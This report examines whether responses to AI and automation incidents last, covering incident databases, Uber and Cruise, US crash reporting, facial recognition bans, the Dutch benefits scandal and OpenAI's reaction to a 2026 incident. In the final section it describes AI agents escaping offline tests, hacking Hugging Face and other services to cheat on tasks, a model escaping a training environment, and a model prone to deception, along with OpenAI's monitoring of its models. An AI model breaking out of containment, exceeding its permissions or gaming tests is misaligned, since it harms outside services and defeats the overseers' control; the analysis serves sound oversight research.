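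Researchers found that a list of ways to reduce AI risk, drawn up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), left out much of what people do after something has gone wrong. They extended it with four groups of responses: corrections and restrictions, such as withdrawing a product; legal and regulatory action; financial measures, such as compensation; and avoidance or denial.

| Source of the entries | Response labels | Labels in the four added groups | Share |
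|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 1,556 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 1,670 | 37.1% |
| OECD monitor | 15,276 | 6,403 | 41.9% |

The added groups account for about 40% of the labels, and the rest fit the categories on the MIT list. More than three-quarters of the classified entries include at least one of the added responses. The shares are similar across the three databases, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on how one set of editors chose its incidents, although all three databases ultimately rely on the press.

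These shares combine responses that differ greatly in how likely they are to last. A court order can bind a company for years, a compensation payment happens once, and a denial may mean that nothing changes. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can even prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need to act. Bana and colleagues similarly distinguished substantive from symbolic hiring after data breaches.

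Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a response in their data may be only an announced commitment, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out. Each entry also relies on one article, and news reports tend to appear soon after an incident, when companies are making promises and have had little time to keep them. The data are therefore best suited to describing first reactions and cannot show whether companies later abandoned the safeguards they promised.

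### Who gets an answer

A much smaller share of incidents leads to a formal acknowledgement. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports in which a system's developer or the organisation using it publicly responds to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and found such a response for only 48. Among incidents added since the tagging began, 5.8% had one.

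The gap between 5.8% and the 71% of entries that Popchanovska and colleagues could classify comes mostly from different definitions. The tag requires a direct statement from the organisation allegedly responsible, while the broader classification also includes lawsuits, police action and advice to users. Somebody must also submit the statement to the database, so some companies probably responded without the editors recording it.

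Richards and colleagues compared similar incidents that did and did not receive a response. They found tentative evidence that, when no law supports the harmed party, organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. For example, an organisation might get a formal investigation, while a user gets a blog post. If the pattern is real, an incident that harms a large business customer could lead to more safety investment than one that does the same damage spread across thousands of users.

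In the incidents Richards and colleagues studied, companies did not appear more likely to respond when everyone knew they were responsible. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system brought few formal responses or none. The strongest demands for action, including new laws, often followed deepfakes whose makers were unknown.

This seems to conflict with Abraham and colleagues' argument that self-driving companies reacted quickly because regulators knew whom to call, but both findings can hold if public demand for action is separate from the ability to act. Outrage over deepfakes can push legislators to pass a law even though no company can fix the problem. An identifiable company can fix its product but may see no need to unless someone has power over it. Self-driving companies need permits to operate and most chatbot developers do not, so being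 identifiable may matter mainly when a regulator can take something away, such as a permit.

Public outcry appears to make a company's response more likely, but the databases make this look easier to measure than it is. They include only incidents that received some press attention, so they omit unreported incidents, whether the company fixed the dangerous fault or ignored it. Journalists are also more likely to ask for a company's response, and to print it, when the story is already prominent.

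### What follow-up records would have to include

Incident databases can give researchers the date of an incident, roughly how much coverage it received and often the first public reaction. They can also show that a type of failure keeps happening. In 2023 a US federal court penalised two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. At least four of the entries that Atherton lists from the summer of 2026 describe courts sanctioning lawyers for similar errors. Courts have clearly continued to punish these errors since the original story left the news, but lawyers still make them. The entries can't show whether the average user has become more careful unless we also know how many lawyers now use AI.

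The databases have no field that would let a researcher calculate what share of an increase in safety investment was retained. According to an analysis on the AI Incident Database's blog, the collection lacks information on costs and on how organisations responded. To calculate that share, a researcher would need entries with sourced, comparable figures for staff, budgets or safeguards at fixed dates, and the entries would have to separate what a company announced from what it did.

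On November 9, 2026, an autonomous bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. Nobody was injured, and the city suspended the service until it had investigated the cause and confirmed that the bus was safe. The AI Incident Database holds the city's notice but has no standard place to record whether the service resumed, what the investigation found, or whether the operator changed the software. The entry could therefore look the same whether the buses returned with a better obstacle detector, which would be a lasting improvement, or returned unchanged after a pause.

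Editors could find some of these details in public sources, such as whether a product is back on sale or a policy is still in force. Companies would usually have to supply staff numbers and budgets, and they have little reason to do so unless a law requires it. At its pace in the summer of 2026, the AI Incident Database adds about 590 incidents a year, so checking each one after one, two and five years would eventually require almost 1,800 checks a year.

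A random sample of 50 incidents a year would reduce the number to 150. The sample would have to include incidents with a single news report as well as famous ones, because companies may be more careful to keep promises that journalists are likely to ask about again.

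## Older AI failures followed over several years

Incident databases rarely record what organisations did after a failure, but investigators, regulators and parliaments have recorded it for a few famous cases. The best-documented involve self-driving cars, police use of facial recognition and a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud.

### Uber after the Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car's software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

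Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff at the time of the crash, but it had no safety division and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the employee's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

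Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. In May, Fortune (2018) reported that Uber would not return to Arizona whatever the investigators found. Nine months after the crash, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, but on a much smaller scale and with new safeguards, as Sherman reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing* (2018).

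| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in each test car | One | Two |
| Top testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Where Uber tested | Several cities | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Checks on drivers' attention | Occasional video reviews | A camera that sounds an alert and notifies a supervisor |
| Braking in an emergency | Held back for one second to avoid false alarms | Immediate |
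| Safety staff | No separate department | A department independent of the developers |

Uber simulated the crash with its newer software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. This was the company's own test, but it suggests that the newer software fixed the fault that killed her.

Uber's organisational changes were slower. In May 2019 it told investigators that it would need four to five years to introduce a full safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020). Just over three months later it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million for a 26% stake in the combined company (Crowe,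 *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*, 2020).

One year after the crash, Uber had a much stronger safety organisation and a tiny test programme, but after three years it had neither. The retained share is zero if only Uber's own staff count, but that figure excludes any people and methods that moved to Aurora. Uber still offers self-driving rides through its app, but other companies now build the cars and do most of the safety work.

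The government's response to the crash was weaker than Uber's. In 2019 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA (2020) replied that it encouraged companies to report on their systems. The NTSB was still asking for mandatory safety information a year later, in its *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). Both 2019 requests remain on NHTSA's public list of open recommendations, but the list's newest entry dates from January 2024, so it may be out of date.

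### Cruise's fourteen months

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), went through a similar sequence faster. On October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then halted driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars to update their software, lost its chief executive, and cut about a quarter of its staff.

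Cruise appointed its first chief safety officer early in 2024, and by the summer it was testing again in a few cities with human drivers on board. But in December, fourteen months after the crash, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and cost of expanding it. GM moved some engineers to driver-assistance systems and soon dismissed about half the remaining staff. The robotaxi programme, and any further work on its safety, had therefore ended before the third anniversary of the crash in October 2026.

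Abraham and colleagues found that Cruise's collision reports fell almost to nothing, but because Cruise left the market, we can't infer much from the drop about whether its reforms worked. A company that leaves the market no longer has crashes to report, but it also stops paying for the tests, staff and procedures that might have made its cars safer, so its exit shouldn't be counted as safety investment.

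### The US crash-reporting order

In September 2024 NHTSA also imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise because its crash reports had left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required those reports. The order initially applied to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It covers self-driving vehicles and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need a driver's constant attention. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

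In September 2017, six months before Herzberg's death in Tempe, the NTSB had already recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report incidents involving automated driving. The recommendation took almost four years to become a requirement, and more crashes happened in the meantime, so the order cannot be credited to the Tempe crash alone. NHTSA's list also still shows this recommendation as open. An open entry therefore does not prove that the regulator did nothing.

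NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment only introduced a new web form. The second added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

The third was the first major loosening. It followed press reports that advisers to the incoming Trump administration wanted to abolish the order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) kept it but reduced what companies must report:

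| Requirement | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Level 2 crash in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Self-driving car hit by another vehicle, with damage of $1,000 or less and no injury | Reportable | Usually not reportable |
| Monthly report from a company with no crashes | Required | Not required |

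Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected to the exemptions and to the lack of action against companies that under-report.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much remains. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, 39% less than the 31,319 under the previous approval. The loss of protection is probably smaller, since some of those hours went on duplicate or empty reports, and companies now fill in the form faster. NHTSA also argues that minor collisions seldom give it a reason to investigate. But more cars now have these systems, so the hours might well have risen if the order had stayed the same.

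NHTSA resisted further cuts in 2026. It refused a request to drop Level 2 systems, saying that reports about them had informed numerous investigations, and it rejected a proposal from a carmakers' association to count the five-day deadline in business days. It also declined to expand the order to cover near misses, total mileage or independent checks of what companies report. Without mileage, outsiders cannot compare companies' crash rates per mile from the reports alone.

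A company that fails to report properly under the order can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. But the current version expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, and the agency also needs White House approval every few years to collect the information. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

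Other federal plans for self-driving cars have been less stable. NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). But in July 2026 the government was developing new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). More than eight years after Tempe, the duty to report crashes is better established than any federal duty to show that a self-driving car is safe before testing it.

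### Facial recognition after 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted their facial recognition businesses within four days of each other. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed its use.

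Two weeks later the public learned about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested that January after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. His case became widely known only after the companies' decisions, though it is often cited as a cause of them. The case strengthened the campaign for legal limits.

Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions lasted longer than a typical attention spike. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely, and in 2024 Microsoft explicitly barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. The limits were incomplete, though. A US Justice Department inventory published in 2024 listed an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition, and in 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching.

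The moratoria also did not cover much of the market. The software in Williams's case came through DataWorks Plus, a specialist supplier that had made no such promise. Another specialist, Clearview AI, said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. A company can therefore keep its promise fully while police use of the technology grows.

Laws covered every supplier but were easier to attack. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston, Portland in Oregon, New Orleans and Minneapolis followed between June 2020 and February 2021. Several restrictions from this period soon weakened:

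| Place | Original restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | In July 2022 the council allowed it for investigating violent crime |
| Virginia | Local police needed the legislature's approval, 2021 | In 2022 a new law allowed it, with accuracy standards and limits on its purpose |
| Vermont | Statewide police moratorium, 2020 | In 2021 lawmakers added an exception for child sexual exploitation cases |
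| California | Three-year ban on its use with police body cameras, 2020 | The ban expired in January 2023 |

New Orleans reversed its ban on facial recognition after only 19 months. Violent crime had risen and the police wanted the technology back, so public concern about crime displaced the earlier concern about the technology. Boston, San Francisco and Portland still had their bans five years after the 2020 protests, but the bans did not always stop searches. San Francisco police sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run them. In New Orleans, officers received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, despite a rule that allowed only searches for specific suspects.

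Most places that weakened their bans replaced them with conditions on how police may use the technology. Detroit's conditions came from Williams's lawsuit. In 2023, before the case was settled, the city's police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The city settled with Williams in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it is still in force in 2026. Detroit's strongest safeguard therefore came four years after the spike in attention, because one victim and his lawyers kept pursuing the case.

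### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. To help decide whom to check, officials used software that scored applications for risk and counted not having Dutch nationality against applicants. The harm also came from officials often demanding the full benefit back over a small mistake, which the courts allowed for a long time. After a damning parliamentary report in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021.

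The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline three years later, and officials have since recognised more than half of them as victims. Five years after the government fell, the state was still settling claims for further losses. This compensation is by far the largest lasting response in any of these cases, but it does not in itself prevent further harm.

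Spending on prevention started later and was much smaller. A new governing coalition agreed to create an algorithm supervisor, which opened in January 2023 as a unit of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, set out a budget of €1 million for the first year, rising to a permanent €3.6 million from 2026. The table compares this plan with the authority's total in the 2025 Dutch national budget, assuming the total includes the unit.

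| Year | Algorithm unit | Whole authority | Unit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €2.0 million | €45.2 million | 4.4% |
| 2025 | €3.0 million | €49.0 million | 6.1% |
| 2026 | €3.6 million | €49.3 million | 7.3% |

If an employee costs about €120,000 a year including overheads, the first budget would pay for eight people and the permanent one for 30. These are planned amounts, so they do not show how many people the unit hired. Still, the planned funding keeps growing until five years after the government resigned, rather than spiking and declining. By 2024 the unit was one of the authority's six directorates, according to a decision by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024). Not all of this growth is due to the scandal, since the EU's AI Act would have required the Netherlands to supervise AI anyway.

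The unit's job is to spot risks, coordinate other regulators and explain the rules. It received no new powers to punish anyone, although privacy law already lets the authority fine organisations or stop them processing data. Experts whom the government consulted in 2023 advised the unit not to take on more goals, partly because its budget was small.

The government's public algorithm register, launched in December 2022, is weaker still. A year later it listed more than 235 algorithms, but no law obliged public bodies to add theirs. Parliament had asked for a human-rights assessment of every new high-risk algorithm, which could stop an agency from using it. The ministry answered that it would at least have new high-risk systems in central government entered in the register, which would make their existence public.

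According to the interior ministry's letter, the regulator also acted on a similar problem elsewhere in government. Students with a migration background were over-represented in checks that used an algorithm to detect student-grant fraud. The tax authority is still under special supervision, and in March 2026 the regulator sent it a new assessment of how it organises privacy protection, the *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026). Such long supervision is evidence of a lasting response, but also of how long an organisation can take to change.

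The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, once asked for its budget to grow from €25 million to €100 million, and a later parliamentary inquiry also recommended at least €100 million a year. The planned budget is about half that, and the authority names money as a limiting factor in its priorities for 2026 to 2028. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, a member of the centre-right VVD party complained that the authority often took untenable positions even though its budget had grown for years. In July 2026 the campaign groups Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International pressed its new chair for more enforcement in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), and warned that European proposals for deregulation were putting privacy rights under pressure.

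### Law, money and organised support

Some of these responses survived, plausibly because they had a legal basis, secure funding and an organised group that wanted them kept. The cases only partly support this explanation.

| Response | What remained | Legal basis | Secure funding | Organised support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety department | Nothing at Uber after the 2020 sale | No | No | Little |
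| Cruise's safety reforms | Ended with the robotaxi business | Partly | No | Little |
| US crash-reporting order | Kept, with a narrower scope | Yes, until 2028 | Part of NHTSA's work | Yes |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Extended without an end date | No | Hardly needed | Yes |
| New Orleans's ban | Largely reversed after 19 months | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes, but also strong opposition |
| Dutch algorithm unit | Planned budget grew until 2026 | Existing privacy law | Yes | Yes |
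| Dutch compensation | Still being settled in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Funding seems to matter most when the response has a continuing cost. Uber and GM could end their safety programmes with a business decision, but the Dutch unit has a permanent budget that a government would have to cut openly. Amazon's moratorium needed no law or budget, because not selling a product requires no staff and resuming sales would have brought criticism.

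A legal basis keeps a response from quietly lapsing but does not protect it from opponents. The New Orleans council changed its ban, which was law, as soon as the police had a persuasive reason. The American crash-reporting order also had opponents, but most of the comments that NHTSA received in 2026 supported extending it. Carmakers may have found a reporting duty easier to accept than the police found a complete ban.

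Organised support is the hardest of the three to test fairly. Almost every safety measure has some supporters, and someone who already knows which measures lasted may assume that those had stronger support. A proper test would measure the supporting groups' membership, money and access to politicians at the time of the incident, and then check which measures lasted.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Years of scrutiny probably made these promises harder to abandon, so companies may be less likely to keep promises made after ordinary incidents. The sample could also understate how often fixes last, since people remember Uber and Cruise partly because their programmes ended abruptly, while a company that fixed a fault and kept it fixed would have given reporters little to write about.

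Companies that leave the market are hard to include in any average. Counting Uber and Cruise as zeros would treat a closed programme like one that still ran cars but had dismissed its safety staff. Leaving them out would hide the possibility that a serious incident, or the cost of responding to it, drives companies out of the market. Researchers could report exits separately and measure the retained share only up to the date of exit, which would give less than three years of data for Uber and little more than one for Cruise.

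## What AI companies changed, spent and promised after incidents

Uber and Cruise stopped building self-driving cars before anyone could tell whether their safety reforms would last. The frontier labs are still growing, but their best-documented incident happened less than five months ago, too recently to show how much of the response will last. Some of the first measures have already ended, while others continue. Outsiders can also check what happened to safety promises the same companies made in earlier years.

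### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the tests offline, but the AI agents got onto the internet, shared information through unauthorized channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other, unnamed services.

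An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Much of the company's response therefore extended an existing safeguard, which partly explains its speed.

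The labs took this incident seriously, although Gwern had expected people to laugh off most warning shots. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". In the same week, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

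### OpenAI's response, step by step

OpenAI described most of its measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. By then it had a second reason to act. On August 7 it had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in. The table separates the two causes as far as OpenAI's statements allow. Reinforcement learning, a term used in the table, is training by trial and error with rewards for success.

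| Date in 2026 | Step | Main reason | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Shut down the service that ran code during training | Incident | Temporary; returned with tighter restrictions |
| Late July to early August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Incident | Ended |
| By August 18 | Largest planned reinforcement learning run put on hold | Incident and Astra | Still on hold on August 26, with no restart date |
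| By August 18 | Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly the incident | Continuing requirement |
| From August 7 | Strictest security level for Astra, and monitoring whenever it uses tools | Astra's capabilities | Continuing requirement |
| Late September | Second pause in training the latest models | New incidents | To end once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
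| September 28 | Press reports that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | That model's test results | Final for that model; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were part of a broader tightening as its models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is at least partly true. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, already required it to slow work on a model like Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Those restrictions were due even without the incident, so they belong to the baseline trend. The incident may still have led OpenAI to apply its rule sooner, but outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

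The short pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 45 days after tracing the break-in to its own agents. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*, it had confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. The delay may have allowed a real improvement. OpenAI tested whether models stay within the targets they have permission to attack. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, went beyond those targets 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the company's own test, but it measures the kind of behaviour that led to the incident.

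The improvement did not carry over to the next version. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task. Unlike NASA, which had to redesign the shuttle's faulty joint only once, an AI company has to train and test good behaviour again in each new model.

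Cancelling the release was probably expensive. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI released three other GPT-6 models that September. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This may well be true, since OpenAI could have released models even faster without them, but checking it would require knowing the company's original schedule.

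The second pause came about two months after the first. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it began hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions during the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate failure on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment.

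The September 20 failure is stronger evidence that the August safeguards were incomplete than the summer incidents are, because it happened after the safeguards were in place. Some of the summer incidents may have happened before then, and better monitoring can reveal failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. If it does, the incidents will overlap, and researchers may never learn how long the response to the Hugging Face incident would have lasted on its own.

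### Where Astra's computing power went

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September 6 post about how much of its research AI agents now do, includes an unusually informative measurement of a safety restriction's effect inside the company. In the week after the August 7 restrictions, the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

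OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, but the three percentages are enough to work out the ratio between the two allocations. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B is the earlier allocation to all others, then 0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B was about 2.9 times A. The table uses 100 as the original total.

| | Before the restrictions | The week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
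| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

OpenAI's restriction on Astra, its most dangerous model, cut work on that model by 59% and the work OpenAI analysed by 2%. As OpenAI intended, the restriction kept Astra out of environments that were not secure enough for it. The rest of the research did not slow, because computing power is too valuable to leave idle and researchers found other uses for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI, awkwardly, published the figures on the same day that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns across the industry.

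The July restrictions, by contrast, sharply reduced computing power for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training and many projects depended on it. Limiting shared equipment in this way can slow a whole research programme. Since a limit on one model mostly moves the work to other models, a regulator who wanted to slow a company down would need to restrict something all its models use, or its total computing power. Moving the work could still make people safer if the other models are less capable of doing harm, but that benefit shrinks as they catch up with Astra.

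The measurement covers only one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI chose to analyse. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra-class allocation went to testing safety and security improvements, so the 59.2% fall may include some safety work. Some of the extra work on other models may also have been safety research. The figures therefore can't show whether safety's share of the total rose or fell. OpenAI researchers set a record in August for experiments per active experimenter, which suggests that research as a whole remained busy, though the company's computing power had also grown.

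### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI's wider monitoring is probably the most durable part of its response so far, because it applies to future training and tests as well as current ones. Lightweight detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

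OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, including when it attempts tasks during training. If the company monitored a quarter of its inference, monitoring would use compute equal to about 5% of all its inference compute and a smaller share of its total compute. OpenAI did not disclose how much it monitors, but a spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

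A cost set as a percentage of use has the advantage of growing with the business. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. If the rules stay the same, spending on monitoring should rise with such growth without anyone requesting a bigger budget.

The same design gives managers a reason to monitor less. They could narrow the definition of work that needs monitoring or switch to a cheaper detector, and outsiders could not tell a harmful cut from a gain in efficiency. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's effort was genuine but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

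### Three percentages that do not compare

Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figure of 20%, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, also of 20%, used a third measure.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | The computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 |
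| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% | The inference compute being monitored | From August 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety work: about 6% | Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development | July 13–20, 2026 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, but Anthropic's figure is useful as a baseline. It covers a week that ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it roughly measures Anthropic's safety effort before the incident could have affected it. If Anthropic repeated the estimate each July, researchers could track changes from that baseline at one of the few frontier labs that matter here. AI-led research and development took about 12% of the same total that week, twice as much as safety, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow down together.

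Published research provides a longer but less direct record. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's publications. This may not mean that Anthropic does less safety research. The author suggests that the company's product side may have become more vocal and more interesting to the public. The sample is also small, with 86 Anthropic posts over about five years, and companies choose which results to publish.

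### Hires, departures and disbanded teams

Staff numbers would be easier to interpret than computing power, but no frontier lab regularly publishes how many people work on safety. The most specific figure for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its governance team. He estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

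OpenAI has also disbanded several teams with a safety role. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In October 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems, and in February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team. OpenAI moved at least some members of each team to other groups, and it described the last change as a routine reorganisation.

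Safety work can continue after a company disbands the team doing it, and researchers who sit beside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate department would. But a separate team has a leader who can object in public and a budget that outsiders can ask about. NASA's budget records showed its staff cuts, but no comparable record would show it if OpenAI's scattered safety staff gradually moved to other tasks.

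Companies also kept hiring during these years. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at a salary of $555,000, to lead its work on dangerous capabilities. Within about two months it had hired someone from Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Such moves raise one company's headcount and lower another's without changing the number of people in the field. An industry-wide count would not be distorted by them.

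Some of any increase in safety staff after July 2026 may also be growth that would have happened anyway, which can be fast. Google DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024. The team grew by about 90% in total over that period, without any incident on the scale of the Hugging Face one.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. It did not say how many people or for how long. Reassigning people is the fastest way to add safety staff, but a company can reverse it just as fast because nobody has to be dismissed. At about the same time, The Next Web noted reports of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers. The total number of safety staff could therefore have risen or fallen over the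 summer.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's superalignment pledge did not follow an incident, so it has no retained share. It is relevant because it was specific and public, and enough time has passed to see what happened to it.

The company announced the pledge in July 2023 together with the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Both resigned ten months later. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

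OpenAI said it dissolved the team to integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was broader than the original promise, which was to fund one team working on one problem, because it could include any work that the company classed as safety, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT.

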